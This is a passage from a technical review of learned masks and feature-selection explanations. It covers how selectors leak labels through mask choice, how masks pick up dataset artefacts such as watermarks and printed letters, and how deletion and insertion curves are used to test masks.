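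The evaluator may have been trained on few single-pixel inputs. If its random masks keep each pixel with probability one half, they keep about 392 of the 784, and a mask that keeps only one almost never occurs. Some of the drop could therefore come from unfamiliar inputs. But the selected pixel could be a black background pixel, whose brightness can't identify ten digits with 96% accuracy, so most of L2X's accuracy must have come from the code.

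*Can We Learn to Explain Chest X-Rays?* (2020) found the same problem in medical images. It trained selectors to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and they encoded the prediction in the selection and left out the important features. It reports that its own method, REAL-X, gave trustworthy explanations according to quantitative tests and expert radiologists. The radiologists' view is useful evidence that the masks made clinical sense, but the quantitative tests are still necessary because a mask over the heart can look right even if the label model relied on something else.

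### Features that decide which features matter

A selector can also keep only relevant features and still hide an important one. Puli and colleagues describe an example from Jethani and colleagues about predicting death in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

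A selector can use troponin to choose the right image and then leave troponin out of the mask. The label model can infer the troponin result from the type of image it receives. The selected image is informative, so the mask looks reasonable and the encoding is harder to notice than a digit code. Puli and colleagues call troponin a *control-flow* input in this example because it determines which other inputs matter.

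A common synthetic test has the same structure. It has eleven independent, normally distributed features, and the label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^U)$. In the dataset called Syn4,

$$U=\begin{cases}x_1x_2 & \text{if } x_{11}<0\\ x_3^2+x_4^2+x_5^2+x_6^2-4 & \text{if } x_{11}\ge 0\end{cases}$$

The correct selection always includes $x_{11}$, but a selector can leave it out by keeping only $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the first case and only $x_3$ to $x_6$ in the second. The label model can then infer the sign of $x_{11}$ from which features were kept, and omitting $x_{11}$ lowers the size penalty for the pair.

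*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves that the two cases don't even need to use different features. If only the sign of $x_{11}$ matters, the selector can remove $x_{11}$ whenever it is positive, and the label model can treat a missing value as positive. The predictions don't change, but the mask omits an important feature on half of the inputs.

Ellinson and colleagues observed something close to this with INVASE. In 20 runs on each of three such datasets, INVASE kept $x_{11}$ about 51% of the time. It found 83% to 90% of the relevant features, and correcting only its errors on $x_{11}$ raised that figure to at least 99.8%. L2X kept $x_{11}$ about 58% of the time, but it also missed many other relevant features, so it is less certain that a code explains its errors.

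Oosterhuis and colleagues got similar results. On two of these datasets, INVASE kept $x_{11}$ for 56.0% and 40.7% of inputs, and L2X kept it for 56.5% and 51.0%.

### Training the label model on random masks

REAL-X prevents the networks from developing a code by training them separately:

1. Train the label model on inputs with randomly chosen features removed.
2. Fix its parameters.
3. Train the selector to keep few features while the label model still predicts well.

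The label model never learns to associate edge pixel number 7 with the digit 7, because the random masks in its training were unrelated to the digits. By the time the selector starts to learn, the label model is fixed and has already been trained on inputs with missing features. Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training prepares a classifier for masked inputs in much the same way.

On MNIST, REAL-X's label model was 93.8% accurate on REAL-X's selections and the independent evaluator was 86.7% accurate, a much smaller drop than L2X's. Some of the remaining gap may come from the selector fitting its masks to the particular errors of its own label model, since the evaluator also learned from random masks. REAL-X kept $x_{11}$ essentially every time in Ellinson and colleagues' tests and in the two comparisons above.

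The main drawback is that the label model must handle any subset of the features. Eleven features have 2,048 possible subsets, but 784 pixels have about $10^{236}$. The label model therefore spends much of its training on subsets that the selector will never choose, and may be inaccurate on the ones it does choose.

This could explain why, in Oosterhuis and colleagues' tests on images of digits and clothing, REAL-X was less accurate than a method that keeps the same pixels for every image. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect instead that REAL-X overfitted by encoding extra information, and that noise added during its training also hurt its performance. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

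REAL-X's results also seem to depend on how people set it up. Oosterhuis and colleagues reported that 41.9% of the features it kept on Syn4 were irrelevant, while Ellinson and colleagues reported 15% in later tests.

### Encoding without an agreed code

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as avoiding information leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues use a stricter definition and say that it leaks.

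Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let the label be their sum. A label model trained on random masks to minimise squared error predicts 1 when it receives no features, because 1 is the average sum. If it receives both features, it predicts the sum exactly.

A selector that can see both coins can take advantage of this. When the coins differ, it keeps neither, and the label model's default answer of 1 is correct. When they match, it keeps both. The predictions are always right with an average of one feature per input, even though knowing the sum requires knowing both coins. The selector uses the hidden values to decide when the default answer will be right, without the label model learning a code.

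Oosterhuis and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the probability of a mask depend only on the values it keeps:

$$P(m\mid x)=P(m\mid x')\quad\text{whenever}\quad x\odot m=x'\odot m$$

In the example, the empty mask has probability 1 for the input $(1,0)$ and probability 0 for $(1,1)$. The two inputs look identical once everything is removed, so the selector breaks the rule.

One test for leakage used a problem with ten binary features and 1,024 equally likely inputs, which was small enough to compute the best accuracy any selector could reach at each mask size without using information from the features it removed. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network that selects features and predicts the label in a single model, all exceeded this limit, so they must have used that information. TabNet made perfect predictions while keeping only two features, which the formula for the label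 makes impossible without leakage.

### When the size limit is too tight

Puli and colleagues use a related definition, in which an explanation *encodes* if the selector's choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give.

Suppose that $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are fair coin flips. When $x_3=1$ the label equals $x_1$ with probability 0.9, and when $x_3=0$ it equals $x_2$ with probability 0.9. A selector that keeps $x_1$ in the first case and $x_2$ in the second encodes $x_3$. Someone who knows only that $x_1=1$ should assign probability 0.7 to the label being 1. If they also know that the selector chose $x_1$, they can infer that $x_3=1$ and raise the probability to 0.9.

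EVAL-X averages the log-probability that the correct label gets from the kept values alone. We can calculate the ideal score for several selectors:

| What the selector keeps | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ and whichever of $x_1$, $x_2$ matters | No | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of $x_1$, $x_2$ matters | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always $x_1$ | No | −0.61 |
| Always $x_3$ | No | −0.69 |

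The selector with the best EVAL-X score overall doesn't encode the answer, and Puli and colleagues prove that this always holds for EVAL-X. But if selectors may pick only one feature, the encoding selector scores best among those allowed. Users often set tight limits because short explanations are easier to read, so the problem is likely to arise in practice.

REAL-X encoded the answer in its mask when it was limited to a single selection. One test used images with four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. REAL-X kept the relevant animal and omitted the colour on every image. On simulated data, it followed the equivalent pattern for at least 80% of inputs.

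Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of features:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the average information that the choice adds about the label beyond the kept values. They set $\alpha=20$. On the four-patch images, the encoding selection's score fell from −0.41 under EVAL-X to −0.87, while a selector that always kept the same animal patch stayed at −0.61. The ranking is now right, but it requires a good estimate of $\phi$. An error of 0.05 in that estimate changes the score by 1, more than the difference between these two selectors. (Some tests that retrain a model after removing the selected features can miss encoding altogether, which a later section covers.)

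Explanations can omit control features even without joint training or a size penalty. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a movie with another. A final sentence determined whether the adjectives applied as written or were swapped. They asked the model for the sentiment about the movie and for all the words it based its answer on. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the movie but omitted the final sentence, which was the control feature.

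### Choosing features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR, satisfies their rule by hiding features from the selector until it has chosen them:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Use the features revealed so far to decide whether to stop.
3. If not, use those same features to choose what to reveal next.
4. Repeat, without ever hiding a feature again, and predict the label from what is revealed.

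A hidden feature cannot affect the final mask because the selector never had access to it. In the coin example, SUWR has to reveal the first coin before it has any information, and that coin alone doesn't determine whether the second one matches. The same restriction would prevent the hindsight bias that De Cao and colleagues found, where a search could drop most of a sequence because it already had the answer.

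The selector must make its first choice without using any of the input, so the probabilities for that choice are the same for every input. Under this rule, if a selector may keep only one feature and every combination of feature values is possible, its choice can't depend on the input.

On the three synthetic datasets with a control feature, SUWR always kept $x_{11}$ and usually chose it first. It also predicted new examples better than the other methods. On Syn4, its AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.810, compared with 0.748 for REAL-X and 0.818 for a model given exactly the right features. However, about 20% of the features it kept there were irrelevant, so avoiding leakage doesn't ensure a minimal mask.

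SUWR also needs a pass through the selector at each step. For images of clothing, Oosterhuis and colleagues reduced the number of steps by revealing a patch of nine pixels at a time. SUWR classified one pair of trousers from two of these patches. It is guaranteed to have used only those patches for its own prediction, but this doesn't show what an existing classifier would use when given the whole image.

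### Replacing features with random values

Hide&Seek keeps the joint training but makes removed features harder to recognise. Ellinson and colleagues use the removal operator from the first section, with replacements drawn at random from the same feature's values in the dataset. When a mask value is 0, the label model receives an ordinary value from another example instead of a special symbol or a constant. In the digit code, the label model would have no obvious way to tell which pixel the selector kept. The mask values are continuous, so both networks can learn by standard gradient descent. The size penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks can learn to predict before they have to discard features.

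The table shows the percentage of relevant features found, followed by the percentage of kept features that were irrelevant. The first two columns are for independent features and the third is the typical time for 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples.

| Method | Syn4 | Syn5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 79 minutes |
| REAL-X | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 76 seconds |
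| Hide&Seek | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 5 seconds |

L2X always had to keep five features, even when only three mattered, which inflates its second figure. Hide&Seek kept $x_{11}$ at a median rate of 100%.

Drawing each replacement separately ignores correlations between features, so the label model could in principle detect unlikely combinations. Ellinson and colleagues tested this by giving every pair of features the same correlation, which they varied from 0 to 0.9, and Hide&Seek still kept $x_{11}$ more than 99.4% of the time. It made more mistakes on datasets that combined real features of credit-card customers with synthetic labels. On the three datasets with a control feature, it found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of the features it kept were irrelevant. INVASE was clearly better on one of the simpler datasets.

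Ellinson and colleagues also argue that leakage is theoretically impossible if masks contain only zeros and ones and masked features are replaced with samples from their distribution given the kept features. The masked inputs would then follow the same distribution as the original data. But their proof assumes a fixed set of kept features, and in practice the selector chooses that set based on the input.

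In the two-coin example, suppose that the selector keeps both coins when they match and replaces both with fresh flips when they differ. The original coins match half the time, but the label model now receives matching coins 75% of the time, so the distribution has changed even though the replacements follow the recommended rule. The experiments therefore support Hide&Seek better than the theoretical guarantee does. Random replacements stopped the networks from dropping the control feature in these tests, though the selector still has access to the features it removes.

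### What a fixed classifier rules out

A fixed classifier cannot learn the digit code. If a mask predictor keeps only edge pixel number 7, training the mask predictor further doesn't change the classifier's output for that nearly blank image. Dabkowski and Gal's predictor has this protection, but L2X lacks it even when explaining a fixed classifier's predictions, because L2X trains a new model to predict the labels from the masked input.

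Joint training is also less risky when the networks have opposing objectives. Żołna and colleagues' mask predictor, for example, learned to make the classifier uncertain. A hole whose shape revealed the class would help the classifier and raise the mask predictor's loss, so training discourages encoding the class this way.

Even when the classifier is fixed, a mask can exploit its existing responses. Agarwal and Nguyen found that photographs with grey regions often got the label "jigsaw puzzle". If a classifier gives that label to a completely grey image, a preservation mask for a photograph of a jigsaw puzzle can remove everything and still get that label, just as the selector in the coin example relied on the default answer. A mask predictor can do more than this because it processes the whole photograph first. It could recognise the class and produce a pattern that the classifier already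 associates with it. Fixing the classifier limits the mask predictor to patterns that already work, but a deep network may respond to many of them.

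## Masks that fit artefacts of one dataset

A fixed classifier may already rely on an artefact of its training data, even though it cannot learn a code from its masks. A mask that marks the artefact correctly shows what the classifier uses, but misleads readers about which features matter for the task. Smoothness penalties, random replacements and the other defences described so far don't help, because the optimisation has worked correctly.

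### How an artefact gets into a mask

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, built a dataset with a known artefact from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added the same translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a classifier could reach 80% accuracy on this dataset by using the watermark alone.

They trained convolutional networks on these photographs, on a version with the watermark on half the images in each class, and on a version without watermarks. They tested every network on held-out images of all three kinds. The table shows the average AUROC in percent.

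| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained with the artefact got the highest score in the table when the test images also had it, and their weakness appears only in the other two columns.

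Suppose we learn a deletion mask for a watermarked dog using one of these networks. The watermark raises the score for "dog" and covers a small area, so the best mask probably includes it. The score does fall when we run the network on the masked photograph, and it falls again when we repeat the test on more photographs from the same source. A mask predictor trained on this dataset could learn to find the watermark in new photographs, and it would appear to generalise well. The watermark goes with dogs in all of these tests, so none of them can show that this association fails in other datasets.

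### Artefacts that masks exposed

A mask that marks an artefact can be very useful if a person recognises the marked region as irrelevant. Fong and Vedaldi present the chocolate-sauce spoon as an example of masks revealing misleading correlations, although they didn't confirm why the classifier depends on it. Two easy tests that would help are counting spoons and jars in all the training photographs for the class and comparing the classifier's accuracy on chocolate sauce with and without a spoon.

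Khorram and colleagues trained the X-ray classifier mentioned earlier to distinguish healthy patients from those with pneumonia or COVID-19. They used COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays with 13,786 training and 1,572 validation images. For some images, masks from their iGOS++ method highlighted a printed letter "R". Grad-CAM's 8 by 8 map was too coarse to pinpoint the letter.

To test the letter's effect, they restored the most important 6% of pixels, mainly the letter, in one blurred X-ray. The classifier then predicted COVID-19 with a probability of 43%. They also restored only the printed text in a few heavily blurred X-rays that the classifier had labelled "normal". The prediction changed to COVID-19 every time, even for patients with pneumonia. These tests show that the text can determine a prediction, but not how often it does so on ordinary X-rays, because sharp text on a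 blurred chest is an out-of-distribution input.

Finally, they used a text detector to find the characters, filled them in, and trained the classifier again on the cleaned images:

| Data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.19% | 95.75% | 91.85% | 93.81% |
| Text removed | 95.93% | 95.70% | 94.49% | 95.08% |

Recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds, rose by 2.6 percentage points. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, stayed about the same, although the paper's abstract reports that both improved.

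The improvement is a little puzzling, because removing a true dataset artefact should lower accuracy on images from the same source. The letters may instead have caused ordinary overfitting, where the classifier memorised which training images had them. The gain in accuracy could also be due to chance in training, since it amounts to about 12 images and the paper gives only one result for each version of the data. The validation images also came from COVIDx, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier trained on the cleaned images works better at another hospital.

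### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that classifiers can also be confident when given only scattered pixels that, unlike a spoon or a printed letter, mean almost nothing to people. They define this *overinterpretation* as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain no meaningful features. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it needn't lower test accuracy, because the patterns may also occur in the test images.

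Their method looks for a *sufficient input subset*, a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where $x_S$ is the image with every other pixel replaced by the dataset's average colour and $\tau$ is a chosen level of confidence. This is a preservation objective with mask values of exactly 0 or 1 and no smoothness penalty. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 by 32 pixels, they used an older search that needs no gradients:

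1. Start with the whole image.
2. Try removing each remaining pixel, and permanently remove the one whose absence lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until no pixels remain.
4. Put the pixels back in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

This takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier for one CIFAR-10 image, and would take about 4 billion for an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore introduced a gradient-based version, Batched Gradient SIS. A single backward pass ranks all the remaining pixels, and the method removes 100 of them at once, so it needs only about 900 passes. In the notation used here, it removes the pixels with the lowest values of

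$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}$$

This is gradient times input, recalculated on the masked image after each removal. The resulting subset always reaches the required confidence, but a smaller one may exist.

Carter and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10. For images classified with at least 99% confidence, an average of 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels was enough to maintain that confidence. When they kept only the last 5% of pixels remaining in their search, about 51 per image, ResNet18 classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for full images. All three networks were slightly more confident on these subsets than on the full images. With a random 5% of pixels, their accuracy fell to about 10%, the chance level for ten classes.

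Four volunteers did much worse when they classified 100 test images from the selected pixels alone. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People classify about 94% of full CIFAR-10 images correctly.

On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, those pixels mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were all in the sky.

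The subsets often lay along the borders of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier relies heavily on backgrounds. But the search method affects where the pixels lie, which weakens this evidence. On CIFAR-10, Batched Gradient SIS also favoured the edges, although the older search mostly hadn't. The older search did put many of ResNet20's pixels along the bottom border, but largely because of how it broke ties. With random tie-breaking, these pixels moved towards the centre.

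A sufficient subset also may not be what the classifier relied on when given the whole image. The search starts from a known prediction, so it has the hindsight bias described earlier. An image with 95% of its pixels blanked out is also far outside the training distribution, so some of the classifier's confidence may come from a quirk of the network rather than something it learned from the data.

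### Training new classifiers on the subsets

To find out whether the patterns belong to the dataset, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image and tested them on the selected 5% of each test image. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Same network, tested on its 5% subsets | New network, trained and tested on those subsets | New network, trained and tested on random 5% |
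|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of CIFAR-10, which generalise from the training images to the test images.

But the original network chose the pixels using the whole image, even for test images. Its choice may therefore reveal its prediction, much as a selector can encode the label in its mask. Carter and colleagues partly anticipated this by choosing pixels that support the network's predicted class rather than the true one, which keeps the true label from leaking when the network is wrong. The prediction can still leak, though, and it is usually right.

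Their results suggest that it did leak. A ResNet20 trained on full images was 92.5% accurate, but one trained on only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose from each image was 94.9% accurate. The extra accuracy must have come from ResNet18's choice of pixels. In all six pairings of different networks, the new network's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of that of the network that chose the pixels.

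The same is true for CIFAR-10-C, which contains the test images with noise, blur and other distortions. ResNet18's accuracy there was 75.1% on full images and 75.2% on the 5% of pixels it chose from each image, and new networks trained on these subsets reached 75.3%. A simple explanation is that the original network made most of the same mistakes when choosing the pixels, so the similar accuracies need not mean that the sparse patterns are as robust as ordinary evidence.

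The ImageNet results are less striking. Inception v3 networks trained on the selected 10% of pixels were 71.4% accurate, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full photographs. But networks trained on a random 10% were 64.5% accurate, and their top five predictions included the right class slightly more often than those of the networks trained on selected pixels (85.4% against 83.7%). A random tenth of a large photograph evidently preserves much of its content, so most of the 71.4% doesn't depend on the selection.

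Other models misclassify most of these subsets, which limits what we can learn from them about the task. The first ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of its own CIFAR-10 subsets, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same full images from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of them. ResNet20 classified 29.2% correctly and VGG16 27.5%.

A subset can support training and still fail to transfer in this way. A network trained on the subsets can learn whatever pattern they share, but the second ResNet18's parameters were fixed before it received any of them, so it can recognise a subset only if it already relies on that pattern. If a dataset has several patterns that each predict the label, two networks can learn different ones and still agree on full images, as in the example with two identical copies of each picture. Quirks and leaked predictions would have the same effect,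 since only a network trained on the subsets can learn to use them.

Carter and colleagues say that the subsets "did not contain model-specific features", because new networks of every type could learn from them. That claim seems too strong given the 25.8%. The subsets may hold patterns that any network could learn, but which one a given network uses depends heavily on chance in its training.

Another of their findings suggests that the problem affects ordinary predictions. At every confidence level they tried, images that a network misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than images it classified correctly. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have left fewer pixels to spare. A plausible explanation is that a small misleading pattern caused some of the errors.

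### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues tested two remedies. An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks, here five trained from different random starts. *Input dropout* sets a random 20% of each image's pixels to zero, during both training and testing. The table shows accuracy for ResNet18. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 newly collected photographs that resemble CIFAR-10.

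| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| Ensemble | 96.1% | 77.0% | 90.3% |
| Input dropout | 94.2% | 80.4% | 86.3% |

Both remedies made the sufficient subsets larger. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people recognise larger subsets more easily. This isn't very convincing for ensembles, because an ensemble is confident only when most of its members are. Its subset may be larger just because it combines several patterns that each mean nothing to people.

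Input dropout improved accuracy on corrupted images but lowered it on new photographs, for all three types of network. Training with missing pixels probably makes a network tolerant of damaged images without necessarily making it rely on the right evidence. The ensemble helped slightly on all three test sets. Neither method removes an artefact from the data, and five networks trained on the same photographs could all learn the same watermark.

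Training against adversarial attacks didn't solve the problem either. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 also had tiny, meaningless sufficient subsets, and so did a vision transformer on ImageNet. The evidence for both is a handful of examples.

### Conspicuous features

An explanation can also highlight something that looks like an artefact but that the classifier hardly uses. Clark and colleagues designed their watermark experiment mainly to measure how often this happens.

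They compared the average importance inside the watermark's area with the average over the whole image. They tested five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a related method that averages over random baselines), deconvolution, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Deconvolution and LRP pass a signal backwards through the network using special rules. They didn't test learned masks.

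The watermark area was about twice as important as the average pixel whenever the test image had a watermark, and about as important as the average pixel when it didn't. Whether the image had one explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance. Training with the watermark mostly on dogs, rather than on half of each class, explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark was most important for networks trained without any watermarks. If these methods show what a network has learned, it should have been much more important for networks trained with it mostly on dogs.

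Clark and colleagues conclude that *salience*, or how much a feature stands out through brightness or sharp edges, affects the explanations more than the feature's usefulness for the task. Two further experiments support this. In one, they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures looked the same, and the retrained networks were about equally accurate, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

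The other experiment brightened or darkened whole photographs of animals and vehicles. For networks trained on images whose brightness indicated the class, AUROC fell from 96.8% to 64.3% once brightness no longer did so. But most of the methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images regardless of how the network was trained.

These results seriously weaken the familiar argument that LRP revealed a classifier's reliance on the copyright watermark in horse pictures. Earlier researchers took as evidence an LRP map that highlighted the watermark. The classifier may rely on the watermark, but LRP might have highlighted it even if it didn't. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and default settings, so the size of the effect may differ with other networks or settings.

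It is not yet known whether learned masks share the problem. Their area penalty should restore a watermark whose removal doesn't affect the score, a protection the five tested methods lack. However, the mask derivative contains the factor $x_i - a_i$, the difference between a pixel and its replacement. With a blurred replacement, this difference is largest around sharp edges, so if several regions would satisfy the objective, gradient descent may favour the most conspicuous one. A simple test is to remove only the watermark and check whether the score changes.

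Even a change in the score doesn't prove that the classifier treats the watermark as evidence for a class. Suppose one measurement $x_1$ is the true signal plus glare, and another, $x_2$, is the glare alone. The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$. Removing $x_2$ changes the output, so a faithful mask may mark $x_2$ even though it can't predict the class alone. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a *suppressor*. They warn that "correcting" a classifier that uses one could make it worse.

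### Reusing masks to crop or reweight images

These errors do more harm when someone feeds the masks back into training. Khorram and colleagues used their masks to decide what to delete, but only after people had judged that a printed letter can't be a sign of disease. A program that crops every image to the highlighted region skips that human check.

In an invented example, an image has two genuine features and an artefact. Each genuine feature indicates the right class 85% of the time in any dataset, while the artefact does so 90% of the time in the training source and 50% elsewhere. All three are otherwise independent. The best classifier for the source takes a majority vote. It is right 95% of the time there and still 85% of the time elsewhere, because the genuine features outvote the artefact when they agree.

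The artefact is the most predictive single feature, so a tight crop might keep only that. A classifier trained on the cropped images would be right 90% of the time in the source and 50% elsewhere. Cropping would therefore lower accuracy by 5 points on the same-source test and by 35 points on other data. Multiplying the image by soft mask values would do less harm than cropping, since the genuine features would remain in the input, but it would still make the artefact easier to learn.

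Carter and colleagues tested an extreme version of cropping by training ResNet18 networks on only a selected 5% of pixels. The networks were 95.0% accurate on these subsets but only 20.9% accurate on full images. Such a network would therefore always depend on the masks and on the older network that produces them. The low accuracy on full images doesn't show that the selected pixels were artefacts, because full images are unfamiliar to the network.

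### Guiding training with a learned mask

A less drastic option is to train on full images and use the mask to influence which regions the classifier relies on. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, do this with ALIGN, which trains a mask predictor and a classifier in alternation. After an initial period of training the classifier alone, each iteration has two steps:

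1. Keep the classifier fixed and update the mask predictor.
2. Keep the mask predictor fixed and update the classifier.

The mask predictor minimises

$$\big(f_y(x \odot m) - f_y(x \odot (1-m)) - 1\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\, TV(m)$$

where $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The first term is lowest when the classifier is certain of the class given the selected region and assigns it no probability given the rest, so it combines preservation and deletion. The classifier minimises its usual classification loss plus a penalty for any difference between its Grad-CAM map and the mask. It also has a regularisation term that encourages consistent predictions and maps when two images are blended. The classifier doesn't train on masked images, so it has little opportunity to learn a label code from them.

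ALIGN could still reinforce an artefact. Suppose we trained it on the cats and dogs with watermarks. If the classifier learned to use the watermark during the initial period, the mask predictor would lower its loss by selecting it. The penalty would then push the classifier's Grad-CAM map towards the watermark, making the watermark even more useful to the mask predictor at its next update. Every term in both objectives uses data from a single source, so none of them favours the animal over the watermark.

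To support the design, Hong and colleagues argue theoretically that a classifier relying only on the object is less sensitive to changes in the background. This assumes that the mask separates the object from the background and that the object indicates the class in the same way everywhere. The argument explains why a good mask would help, but it doesn't show that this training produces one.

They also compared the learned masks with masks from Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, and with the brightness of each pixel. Using Segment Anything's masks as the target lowered accuracy on all four sources in the VLCS collection, compared with using no masks. Brightness did about as well as the learned masks on one source, VOC2007 (86.90% against 86.91%), but worse on the other three. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the mask found the right evidence.

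ALIGN's evaluation does test transfer to an unseen source. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs in five classes from four existing datasets. Terra Incognita has about 11,000 wildlife photographs in ten classes from four camera locations. Hong and colleagues trained on one source at a time and tested on each of the other three without retraining, which gives twelve pairs per collection. They compared ALIGN with plain training and with SGT, SGDrop and DRE, three other methods that use saliency maps during training. Averaging their published results over the twelve pairs gives:

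| Method | VLCS accuracy | VLCS AUROC | Terra Incognita accuracy | Terra Incognita AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.6% | 73.4% | 31.1% | 47.6% |
| SGT | 63.4% | 68.8% | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| SGDrop | 60.5% | 68.7% | 34.5% | 46.5% |
| DRE | 64.2% | 72.4% | 32.7% | 48.0% |
| ALIGN | 65.9% | 72.0% | 31.8% | 53.3% |

ALIGN's results are mixed, although Hong and colleagues say it consistently outperforms the alternatives. On VLCS it had the best accuracy in eight of the twelve pairs, once by only 0.01 points. On Terra Incognita it had the best accuracy in one of twelve pairs, and plain training beat it in six. Its average AUROC there was clearly the best, so it may rank the images better while choosing the wrong class about as often.

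When Hong and colleagues removed the mask penalty from ALIGN, they reported results identical to DRE's, so the two methods appear to differ only in that penalty. Adding the penalty raised average accuracy on unseen sources by 1.7 points on VLCS and lowered it by 0.9 points on Terra Incognita. ALIGN therefore doesn't show the severe harm seen in the cropping example, but the penalty's benefit is small and depends on the data.

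Terra Incognita is arguably the harder test of whether masks avoid artefacts, because photographs from a fixed camera share a background. If certain animals appear mostly at certain cameras or times of day, a model can predict the class from the background. Hong and colleagues measured transfer only through the classifier's predictions. Their numerical measures of explanation quality use test images from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether the masks still mark the animal in photographs from other locations.

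## Testing whether a mask generalises

A second test of a mask is informative only if the removal operator, the classifier, the network that produced the mask, or the source of the images differs from the one used when learning it. Most published tests change at most one of these.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined the deletion and insertion scores quoted in earlier sections. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on human labels. Scoring a map against a box drawn around a car penalises the map for marking the road, even if the classifier used the road.

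For the deletion score, we sort the $n$ pixels from most to least important according to the map and remove them in that order. If $p_k$ is the class probability after $k$ removals, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability dropped sharply early on. The insertion score uses the same formula but starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

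Suppose the redundant classifier from earlier, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, also has a third feature that it ignores. All three features equal 1, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. If we delete them in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the output goes 1, 1, 0, 0, and the score is $(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.50$.

| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.50 | 0.83 |
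| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The first order is correct. It gets the same insertion score as the second, because $x_1$ alone already brings the output to its maximum. The second and third get the same deletion score, because the output falls only when both useful features are gone. It therefore helps to report both scores.

Deletion and insertion scores also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, since a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because on a plain background an oval group of restored pixels might get the label "balloon" from its outline alone.

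*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts far from it. The paper found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion, so a method can improve one score by changing how coarse its maps are. Some studies stop after removing 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, as *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) points out, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

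### Scoring a mask on its own objective

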